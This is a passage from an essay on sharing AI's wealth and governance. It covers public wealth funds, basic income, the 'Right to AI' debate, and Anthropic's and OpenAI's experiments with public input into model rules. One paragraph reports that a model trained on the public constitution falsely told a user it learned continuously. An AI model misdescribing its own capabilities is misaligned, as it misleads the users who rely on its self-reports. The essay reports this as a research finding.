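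Sanders's bill would also give the public a say through a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members, the Senate would confirm them, and the commission could vote the public's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. But the commission would have a conflict of interest. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* points out that taxpayers' returns would depend on companies that displace American workers. A commission that voted to slow automation might therefore reduce everyone's yearly payment. The article also says the bill would be hard to pass.

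OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI and could pay them the returns directly (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The Decoder notes that the paper leaves the financing to policymakers and AI companies. The paper is mostly about the United States, although it says that solutions must eventually be global.

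Altman has since floated the idea that OpenAI and the other leading AI companies should each give 5% of their stock to a fund for the government and citizens, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. That is a tenth of what Sanders wants from each company. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that Trump also showed interest in a public share of AI that June. Zuckerman suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned shares in them would have a reason to protect their value.

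### Dividing a $7 trillion fund

Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion. The size of each payment would depend on who is eligible.

| Recipients | Approximate number | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| US residents | 342 million | $1,020 |
| Everyone in the world | 8.3 billion | $42 |
| People living on less than $3 a day | 800 million | $440 |

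In the United States, $1,020 is about a sixteenth of the official poverty line for someone living alone. It would help with rent for a few weeks but would not replace a wage. For the poorest people in the world, $440 is about $1.20 a day, a very large addition to an income below $3 a day. Sanders defends the bill by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". That is a better argument for the second or third row than for the first, but members of Congress answer only to American voters.

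Altman's 5% would give each US resident about $100 a year if it covered the same companies at the same prices. Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen, while Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000.

If AI did most of the world's work, AI companies' shares might be worth many times more, and the fund's payments would grow with them. This is an advantage of owning shares over receiving a fixed sum. But the shares could also collapse, and a company that makes no profit usually pays no dividends, so the fund might have to sell some of its stock to keep up the payments.

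A government can cut such a payment, as Alaska's did. The state's oil fund has paid each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 in most years since the early 1980s. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's savings from ordinary spending but does not guarantee the dividend. Alaskans could at least vote against politicians who cut it. Americans could do the same under Sanders's bill, but the programmer in Manila could not, even if Congress had included her in the payments.

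### Basic income at home and worldwide

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work or need the money. Elon Musk wants something more generous, a "universal HIGH INCOME" that the federal government would pay by cheque to deal with unemployment caused by AI.

A payment of $1,000 a month to every US resident would be difficult to fund because it would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now spends. To cover this, a wealth fund earning 5% a year would need about $82 trillion, nearly 12 times Sanders's estimate. Taxes could pay for it instead, but if wages disappeared, most of the revenue would have to come from profits and other income from property. The owners of AI companies would then have the strongest reason to oppose the tax and the most money to fight it.

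A universal payment is probably safer than one for the unemployed alone, because well-connected people receive it too and will defend it. But everyone would depend on the same decision by a legislature, and people whose labour has no market value could not make up for a lost payment by finding work. Huang raised a similar objection in a panel discussion published by The UnPopulist as *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, arguing that both basic income and the Windfall Clause treat people as dependants and asking what reason companies would have to keep honouring the arrangement.

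Putting the payment in a constitution would help, since a legislature could not then cancel it in a single budget. The guarantee would also need a court willing to enforce it, a government that obeyed the court, and voters who kept enough influence to punish a government that disobeyed.

National schemes leave out most of humanity. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend system to share concentrated AI wealth across borders. In one design that the Windfall Trust's researchers have explored, the trust's assets would belong to all of humanity, and it would pay the poorest people first and then gradually raise the minimum, according to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. Paying the poorest first would protect subsistence better than giving everyone in the world an equal dividend of $42.

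Companies or governments would still have to fund the trust. Once it owned assets outright, a company could not take them back merely by changing its mind, so recipients would be more secure than if they relied on a yearly donation. But the assets would have to be held in some country, and its government could freeze or tax them. Spreading them among several countries would reduce that risk, though foreign recipients would have no vote in most of those countries.

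### Ownership before the gains arrive

Huang and Manning favour predistribution, which means giving people the means to gain from AI before wealth becomes concentrated, rather than sharing it out afterwards. They would encourage AI companies to sell shares to the public, share computing power across countries, and support open-source AI that outside programmers can adapt. They would also invest in internet access and in tools that help workers do more. They argue that people who own part of the economy are harder to ignore than people who wait for a payment.

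Many of these measures help only while human work still has value. A nurse with a good diagnostic tool may treat more patients and earn more, but the tool won't help her earn a living once an AI can do her whole job. Education and job-search software have the same limit. Shares would still provide income if there were no jobs left, so ownership is the part of the proposal that could secure a livelihood under near-complete automation. Later designs for AGI projects build on the same idea, through shareholding or equity reserved for countries outside the project.

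If people must buy those shares, the poor will own few, because a family that struggles with rent cannot invest much. If governments give them away, the poor may soon have to sell. Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many people sold theirs cheaply while a small group of investors gained control. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their shares to pay for an operation.

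Property is usually harder to take away than a benefit. A government can often end a benefit by ceasing to pay it, but to seize millions of people's shares it must act against each owner, and many constitutions require compensation. Property is less protected against taxes. If the programmer in Manila owned shares in an American AI company, US courts would probably stop anyone from taking them without compensation. But the United States already withholds 30% of foreigners' dividends unless a treaty sets a lower rate, and she has no vote on whether that rate rises.

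## The proposed "Right to AI" and the case against democratizing AI

A public payment or a block of shares can let people live off AI without giving them any control over it. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) claims that every person and community affected by AI also has a right to help govern it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich had already argued against proposals of this kind in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), which gives five reasons not to bring more people into more decisions about AI. He would make the government agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic, rather than leave decisions about AI to companies.

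### A right to govern

Mushkani and colleagues define the Right to AI as the "capacity and entitlement to shape, critique, and govern" the AI systems that affect people's lives. It goes further than existing rights over automated decisions. In the European Union, for example, if a computer rejects someone's loan application, the applicant can usually ask for a person to review that decision. The Right to AI would also let people influence what the lender's system is for, what data it uses and how much risk of error is acceptable.

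The "Right to AI" is modeled on the "right to the city", which the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre proposed in 1968. Lefebvre thought that residents should shape a city together, rather than leave it to planners and the property market. Mushkani and colleagues extend this to AI because they regard it as infrastructure, like the water supply or schools. By their criteria, infrastructure affects most of society, is needed in daily life, and requires collective management. The last criterion comes close to assuming what they want to prove. The comparison is also compatible with much less public participation than they ask for, since most people are content to elect a council to run the waterworks rather than run it themselves.

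### Four grounds for the right

The first argument for a Right to AI is democratic legitimacy. AI is used to help decide who gets a loan or a university place, and the people affected by such public decisions should have input into them. This is the all-affected principle again, and it raises the same difficulty about whom to include.

The second is social justice. Models learn from large datasets that may contain little about the values and customs of minorities, so they can misrepresent minorities or leave them out. Mushkani and colleagues want members of these groups to take part in designing the models.

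The third ground is epistemic autonomy, the ability to form one's own view of what is true or valuable. If most people ask their questions of models from a few companies, those companies could narrow the range of opinions that people encounter. This fear is reasonable, but a choice among many competing models might protect people's independence just as well as taking part in governance would.

The fourth ground is that the public produced the training data. Companies trained their models on what people had written, drawn and recorded, and now sell the results. Mushkani and colleagues compare this to the enclosure of common land. They propose data trusts, which would hold a community's data on its behalf and decide who may use it and on what terms.

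These grounds favour different people. A translator who has published for thirty years has a strong claim based on data. The patient in Nairobi may have contributed almost nothing, although he has more to lose if hackers use a model to attack his hospital. Supplying data also seems a better reason to be paid than to be in charge, much as a firm that supplies steel for a bridge gets no vote on where the bridge goes. Democratic legitimacy is therefore the main ground for giving people a say in decisions about frontier AI.

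### Arnstein's ladder and the four tiers

Mushkani and colleagues measure participants' power with a scale that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in programmes to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and had seen officials hold many meetings that changed nothing. Her scale, the ladder of citizen participation, has eight rungs, listed here from the bottom up with examples from an invented AI company.

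| Rung | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Set up a public panel to make its plans look popular |
| Therapy | Run workshops to cure people of their worries about AI |
| Informing | Publish a description of a new model and take no questions |
| Consultation | Survey the public, then do as it likes |
| Placation | Give a few citizens seats on a committee that it can overrule |
| Partnership | Agree on rules with a public body, so that neither can change them alone |
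| Delegated power | Let a citizens' body make the final decision on some matters |
| Citizen control | Hand over the system to the people who use it |

Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation forms of tokenism, and thought citizens have real power only at the level of partnership or above. Mushkani and colleagues find that AI developers usually go no further than informing or consultation.

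They then reduce the ladder to four tiers for AI. In the lowest, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. In the next, private companies consider some public feedback but keep control of the data and the models. Above that, governments set binding rules and consult the public about them. At the top, citizens govern AI through assemblies, cooperatives and data trusts, which set a model's goals and ethical limits. Each step up requires new institutions, such as regular feedback channels for the first, compulsory audits and councils with legal powers for the second, and enforceable ownership of data for the third. In fields like medicine and aviation, citizens would set the aims and leave the technical details to specialists.

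The tiers rank arrangements by who is in charge, which does not always reflect how much say people have. An unelected government may give its people less influence than a company that has bound itself to follow a citizens' panel. The top tier also does nothing for outsiders, since a town that fully controlled its own model would qualify even if the model caused harm in the next town.

### What nine projects achieved

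Mushkani and colleagues review nine projects that involved the public in AI, of which WeBuildAI has the clearest result. Its researchers worked with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and chooses who receives each donation. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers used these choices to model each participant's priorities. When a donation came in, each model's preference counted as a vote on where it should go. In a test on past donations, this method tended to choose organizations in areas with more poverty and less access to food than those the charity's staff had chosen. Participants also said they trusted and understood the process better.

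In another project, speakers of more than 30 African languages built the data needed for machine translation. Some outsiders have since repackaged this kind of community work for sale. Māori groups in New Zealand kept more control by setting their own rules on who may use data in their language, so their project is probably the closest of the nine to citizen control. Across the projects, participation worked better when it began early and came with money and training. People consulted late had little chance to change the basic design.

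Seven of the nine projects concerned a particular task or a community's own data, so the participants knew the problem firsthand. The other two dealt with general-purpose language models. PRISM surveyed 1,500 people from many countries about how such models should behave, and Anthropic asked members of the public to help write principles for one. The main result Mushkani and colleagues report for both is that they revealed disagreements. The public did not decide in either project whether a company should train a model, or how fast. The nine projects are good evidence that participation can improve small systems, but they tell us very little about frontier AI.

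*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It accepts that people might democratize a small, specialized system, but calls the idea "illusory" for large language models because of the technical effort, organization and energy they require. It compares these models to nuclear power, which only powerful institutions can operate.

The comparison does not support such a strong conclusion. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. A majority of 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. The voters could decide whether the country should have a working reactor even though hardly any of them could have run one.

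### Himmelreich's five objections

Himmelreich objects to the demand for direct and broad participation at every stage, from designing an AI system to using it. The table lists the unstated premises that each of his objections seems to need.

| Objection | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grounds | Only certain kinds of power, such as a government's power to compel, need democratic approval. Making or using AI is not normally power of that kind. | Legitimacy does not require public participation in AI. |
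| Redundancy | Legislatures, courts and regulators already govern the people who make and use AI. New bodies would cover the same ground. | Participation adds little except another layer. |
| Cost | Taking part requires time, money and commitment. Some people have much less of these to spare. | Broad participation produces injustices of its own. |
| Moral myopia | People who take part attend to what concerns them. Some important interests are unpopular, or belong to people who are absent. | Popular decisions overlook those interests and create new moral problems. |
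| Wrong remedy | The injustices of AI come largely from unequal conditions in society. Participation need not change those conditions, and a majority may be content with them. | Participation is the wrong kind of response to injustice. |

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common objections to democratizing AI look plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratization may have real drawbacks and object only to dismissing it too early.

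In the essay *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann rejects the idea that technology companies share in democratic legitimacy simply because they operate in democratic countries. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues add, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, that democracy is at heart a fair and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. On that view, a decision can need public approval even if nobody is compelling anyone. Shue's theory gives a narrower and stronger reply, because it entitles people to influence over any company that controls their security. But people could exercise that influence through a legislature, so Himmelreich can give up his premise about AI and still deny that everyone must take part directly.

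**Redundancy.** Zimmermann's example of police software in Germany suggests that existing institutions leave gaps. Several German states use a system from the American company Palantir under names such as HessenData and VeRA, which conceal its origin. These states have elected parliaments and independent courts, yet Zimmermann finds too little informed debate about whether citizens want a foreign company in their security services. She wants public input before officials sign such contracts. Himmelreich could agree with this and answer that the parliaments should do their job. The case is a good argument for earlier scrutiny, but it does not settle whether a new citizens' body should provide it.

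*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that companies would spend much less on democratic processes than they could lose through rushed compliance with new laws, a forced break-up or a collapse of public trust. This may persuade a chief executive, but it does not answer Himmelreich's complaint, which is about injustice. A nurse on night shifts still cannot attend as many meetings as a retired lawyer. Drawing participants by lot and paying them for their time is a better reply, because it asks a lot of only a few people and does not favour those with free evenings. Mushkani and colleagues leave open who would pay.

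AI might also make participation easier by translating and summarizing what thousands of people say. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) concludes that parts of this process work in carefully designed settings, but not yet reliably elsewhere. Using it to deliberate about AI companies could create a conflict of interest, because the companies' own models might summarize the public's complaints about them.

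Zimmermann concedes that democracies are slow, open to misinformation and prone to ignore experts, but thinks control by corporate boards is worse. She would repair the institutions that inform the public, especially journalism and activism. This is a fair answer to someone who would leave AI to its developers, but it is less effective against Himmelreich, who wants accountable public agencies and can argue that they avoid the problems of both democratic and corporate control.

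Acosta-Navas and colleagues more usefully claim that democratic governance is particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes. Sen's observation that famines do not occur in functioning democracies fits this claim, but the people at risk of starving in those democracies could vote. Voters have less reason to prevent a disaster abroad.

Lin's *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* describes an algorithm, widely used in US hospitals, that directed less help to Black patients than to equally ill white patients. It treated past spending on a patient as a measure of need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients. A public vote on the algorithm would not have ended the unequal treatment behind those figures, which is roughly why Himmelreich considers democratization the wrong remedy. Lin replies that injustice also includes the unequal power to decide how such systems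 work, so sharing that power can be part of the remedy. She agrees that some ways of democratizing AI would do little good or even strengthen an unjust hierarchy. Companies can also use the word "democratizing" to avoid scrutiny, which she calls "democracy washing". But she thinks Himmelreich has criticized only one form of democratization.

### The power to contest a decision

Researchers, rather than a vote or a citizens' panel, exposed the hospital algorithm, and they could do so because they had access to a hospital's records. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs more opportunities like this to challenge what AI companies do, as well as opportunities to take part in the companies' decisions.

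There are two main worries about participation that a company runs itself. The participants may not represent everyone with an interest in a general-purpose model, whose uses keep changing. The company also chooses the questions, and may leave out those that threaten its business. Interviews with people who work in commercial AI suggest that companies usually consult the public quickly and on narrow points, after deciding what to build. A consensus among participants can then hide that nobody asked the people who would have objected, although an outside challenge can reopen the matter.

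Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for effective challenges. People must be able to organize, since few individuals can afford to take on a large company. Power must be divided among several bodies, and the public must have independent sources of information. They add that groups can build more pressure when they have several channels for a challenge. Their example is robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often from people who owed nothing. A whistleblower, journalists, social media campaigns, a class action, an ombudsman and parliamentary inquiries all helped expose the scheme, and a royal commission reported on it in 2023. The challenge succeeded only after the government had spent several years pursuing people for false debts.

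Dividing power inside a company is difficult. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman without giving clear reasons. Staff threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within days. Cohen and Suzor think a board with the power to remove an executive has little formal incentive to explain itself, and they would prefer many partly independent bodies that check one another. Such bodies also need protection. Most members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them.

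Cohen and Suzor therefore suggest several legal changes. Legislators could protect internal safety staff from arbitrary dismissal and require companies to fill some of these posts, as European law does for data protection officers. They could stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they inspect. They could also give public-interest groups the right to enforce promises developers make in government contracts, and let people bargain jointly over the use of their data. Rules on auditors' independence would considerably strengthen the White House Accord, which leaves open who chooses the auditors.

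### Power-sharing liberalism

The political philosopher Danielle Allen takes another position between Himmelreich and the Right to AI. In *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023), Allen argues that liberal thinkers have too readily treated political power as less important than a fair distribution of wealth, and that no increase in income makes up for losing a share in government. This resembles Shue's refusal to trade participation for food, but Allen bases it on the value of self-government as well as the protection that a say provides. Her power-sharing liberalism accepts differences in wealth and position as long as they do not let some people dominate others.

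Allen and several co-authors applied this to AI in 2024. They want governments to steer the technology towards human flourishing, rather than wait for harms and punish them. They recommend investing heavily in public goods, government personnel and democracy itself. One such public good might be a computing centre where university researchers could study models without a company's permission. Hiring more technical staff would help an elected government understand what it regulates.

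This is close to what Himmelreich wants. Both put ordinary government institutions at the centre, and neither requires millions of people to attend meetings about AI. But unlike Himmelreich, Allen thinks justice requires shared power in its own right, so she could not be satisfied with agencies that governed AI well while most citizens had no influence over them.

### The objections applied to frontier AI

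Suppose a company has just trained a model that is much better than its predecessors at breaking into computer systems, and wants to release it in three weeks. A citizens' assembly would take months to organize. Few of its members could interpret the test results, and many of the best experts work for the company. A competitor may release a similar model in the meantime. Himmelreich's objection that participation is expensive is strongest here, because participation in each release would also be slow.

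However, the public could have its say earlier. An assembly or a legislature could decide in advance that nobody may release a model that would help an amateur disable a hospital. A regulator with enough staff could then test each model against the rule within weeks. The Austrian voters did something similar when they ruled out a power station and left the engineering to others. Such rules become outdated as models improve, so the regulator needs some discretion, and outsiders need a way to challenge how the regulator uses it.

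Scarce expertise is a good reason to let specialists answer technical questions, such as whether a model can find a particular kind of security flaw, but not to let them decide how much danger other people should accept in return for faster cures. These questions are hard to separate in practice, because someone has to decide which tests to run and what score is good enough. If only the developer can make those choices, a rule the public sets on acceptable danger may have little effect.

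The objections about weak grounds and redundancy have little force in this case. The power to expose hospitals to attack needs public control, and existing laws on frontier models mostly let the developer decide whether to build the next model. Himmelreich may still be right that the best way to fill that gap is to give an existing regulator more power and better staff. The argument that participation is the wrong remedy for injustice also partly holds, since a vote on the release would not by itself help a programmer whose clients no longer need her.

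Moral myopia becomes a greater problem when the effects cross borders. The assembly in this example would probably consist of Americans, and so would the electorate behind the regulator. Even with an excellent procedure, they could accept a risk that falls mainly on people in Kenya. More participation within the United States might make the decision more legitimate for Americans without protecting the patient in Nairobi.

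He could more easily gain a right to challenge the release than a vote on it, because a challenge does not require defining a world electorate. But Cohen and Suzor note that courts can intervene only where the law already sets a limit, and that some countries require a claimant to show a concrete injury, which rules out many cases about future harm. Congress would have to create a right for foreigners to object before a release, and foreigners cannot vote for Congress.

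## AI companies that asked the public what their models should do

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI began asking the public how AI models should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a constitution and trained a research model on it. OpenAI first paid outside teams to design ways of consulting people and later ran its own survey about the rules for its models. Both companies kept the final decision on how their models should behave.

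### How Anthropic wrote a constitution from public votes

Anthropic introduced a training method called Constitutional AI in 2022. In its main stage, a model writes two answers to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a written principle, and training makes similar answers more likely. In an older method, paid workers choose between answers, and outsiders cannot see their reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate. But Anthropic's staff chose the principles, taking many from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

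*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public choose what a model should do. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though its tools could not match them by race. After pilot runs attracted too many junk answers, the researchers screened out people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI recently. They assumed that this would not skew the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people hear of a product without following the news about it, so the screen probably excluded more people than that figure suggests.

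Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements. Each person chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and could add a statement after casting at least 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because rewording a constitution would not enable a chatbot to do so.

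Polis then grouped people by how they had voted. Its software placed people with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map and divided the map into clusters, in this case two. For each statement *s*, the researchers estimated what share of each group would agree and multiplied the two shares:

Group-aware consensus (*s*) = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

This formula favours statements that both groups like. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 95% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, about 77% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.38. A statement that 75% of each group supports has slightly fewer supporters overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.56.

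*Alignment as Jurisprudence* nevertheless warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because although the formula protects a large group of people who vote alike, when there are only two groups a small religious minority would probably fall inside one of them and have little effect on that group's score.

Anthropic's standard constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the researchers accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in both groups. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the standard one.

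Participants mostly agreed with each other. On the median statement, the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" differed by about 75 percentage points. However, much of this agreement was on mild statements, such as that an AI should be kind and honest. Two statements on whether the common good should come before individual liberty failed because the groups disagreed. Participants also did not have to decide what a model should do when honesty and kindness conflict, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

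### What changed in the model

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and the needs of people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. It also had some unusual principles, such as choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

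| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 points, give or take 9 | 8 points, give or take 9 |
| Social bias in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

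The bias test uses questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text and measures how often a model falls back on a stereotype. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on it. This match is the best evidence that the participants changed the model's behaviour. Raters also compared how harmful the two models' answers were, and the scores differed by 22 points, barely enough to be statistically significant. The paper labels this scale inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

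A sample of Americans produced a model whose political answers resembled American opinion less. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality, which suggests that people may not want a chatbot to share their views.

The two models also answered some prompts differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the standard model gave no view. The public model would not tell a very scary story about death, because participants had asked for the "least scary" responses. Participants also wanted the AI to learn from its mistakes, and training on that principle led the public model to falsely tell a user that it learned continuously. The researchers picked prompts likely to bring out differences, so these examples do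 not show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

Anthropic had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". In practice, it used their constitution to train a research model. According to *Democratic AI is Possible*, Anthropic later used one of the constitution's clauses in training a model it released.

### OpenAI's ten experiments

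In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically, "within the bounds defined by the law" (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

Moats and Ganguly reviewed the ten projects in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program*. They contacted all the teams and interviewed members of about half, by video call or email. They found that almost all the teams used some variation on Polis. A team would recruit a representative sample, let people write statements and vote on each other's, and calculate which statements had broad support. OpenAI had more or less asked for this approach by requiring at least 500 participants, preferring online methods that could handle many more, and illustrating its call for proposals with a system much like Polis.

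The teams differed mainly in how they used AI. Common Ground put three or four people at a time in a video call with an AI moderator. A Harvard team condensed people's comments into a short list of opinions. The Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot ask people why they would respond in a certain way to a situation such as a question from a user considering an abortion. The chatbot kept asking until it reached a value that people with different politics might share.

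Moats and Ganguly doubt that such general values are much use. Even if Republicans and Democrats both respect the wisdom of elders, a model cannot work out how to answer most questions from that. A University of Washington team avoided the problem by asking about particular cases, such as what a model should tell someone whose guest refuses to leave the apartment. The team varied details such as the state the user lived in, because a good answer may depend on them.

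Consensus can also hide disagreements that matter. The Recursive Public project, led by the British think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan, mapped the range of opinions instead of extracting the popular ones. vTaiwan's representatives said they use statements only to start in-person negotiations. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, worked with African artists on an image generator that could trace its pictures back to the artists whose work it used, so they could get credit or payment. Moats and Ganguly note that this was the only team to work out how an affected community could own part of what a model produces.

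Their own small focus group shows what a large survey could miss. They asked some teachers in Kolkata to write quiz questions with ChatGPT and expected them to complain about its Western examples. The teachers did not mind a sentence about a quick brown fox, but they laughed when ChatGPT replaced it with one about Durga Puja, a local festival. It was hard to tell whether they were charmed or amused by the clumsy attempt. One teacher had a more practical worry, that students could learn to predict the questions if schools across the country used the same tool. A survey statement that AI should respect local cultures would probably have won wide support without revealing this problem.

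The teachers came through the researchers' personal networks, so their views may not represent those of teachers in general. A company whose model is used in many countries also could not run such a session in every school. But Moats and Ganguly point out that organizers of large online votes could ask people to try a tool and then report problems, instead of asking only for principles.

They also quote Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX, who called consultations with nothing at stake "market research". OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not bind it. It later set up a team of researchers and engineers to collect public feedback and build it into OpenAI's systems, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. According to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*,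 the grant projects had found that opinions could change from day to day and that it was hard to recruit people across digital and cultural divides.

Many of the grant recipients told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI had not interfered with their work but did not seem very interested in the results. Some suspected that OpenAI already had a plan. These are impressions from a few interviews, and OpenAI does appear to have involved members of at least two teams in its later work.

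### Public input to the Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The company published a first draft in May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that by February 2025 it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They did not comment on the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the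 time.

That figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI chose the prompts, and its own model interpreted the rules. As the company acknowledges, earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from the model rather than the document.

Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers, with help from AI, turned these into proposed changes and submitted them for internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarizes the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also wanted more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because someone could use it to target individual voters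 on a large scale. Participants favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults too, but OpenAI postponed that decision.

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent out a million of them. But this is also a flaw in the survey's design, since OpenAI could have explained the danger and asked again. It did not take its final proposals back to the participants.

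In October 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* that OpenAI had said it would allow erotic content for adults. Survey participants had wanted this less than two months earlier, but the company chose the timing, and the survey may not have influenced the decision.

OpenAI also used the survey to build a dataset, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes. The dataset combines 986 prompts with around 15,000 criteria for a good answer, some of which participants wrote themselves. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the model to warn the manager about the law and challenge the stereotype.

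Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria by asking 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Of two answers, individuals preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons. The criteria therefore predict a group's average preferences fairly well but one person's preferences poorly. Hitzig and colleagues offer the dataset as a tool for research and diagnosis, and stress that it represents the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

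OpenAI's staff still write and approve the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that people from several departments approve the final text. The company says public feedback has led to many changes, but it does not promise to adopt any particular kind of suggestion.

Meta has collected opinions on a larger scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents its Community Alignment dataset, in which people in five countries made 233,319 comparisons of AI answers. Developers can use the dataset to train models on more varied preferences, but they are not required to.

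### How much power the companies gave up

The Democracy Levels framework, from *Democratic AI is Possible*, rates how much of a decision an organization has handed to a democratic process. The idea comes from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the machine.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the company, which interprets the results as it likes |
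| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | The process makes a binding decision |
| L4 | The company must start a binding process whenever certain conditions arise, such as plans to deploy a more persuasive model |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes |

The framework's designers say Anthropic's exercise arguably moved the company from L0 to L1. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set out beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. The other ratings below follow from the framework's definitions.

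| Exercise | Who took part | What they could influence | Was the company bound? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults who followed AI at least a little | The principles of a research model | No | L0 to L1 |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | Ten teams and the people they recruited | Methods for consulting the public | No | L0 |
| Model Spec survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Changes to the rules for OpenAI's models | No | L1 |
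| CoVal | Mostly the same people | A dataset | No | L0 |

None of these exercises ranks above consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. OpenAI's survey reached people in more countries than Anthropic's exercise, but did not give them more power.

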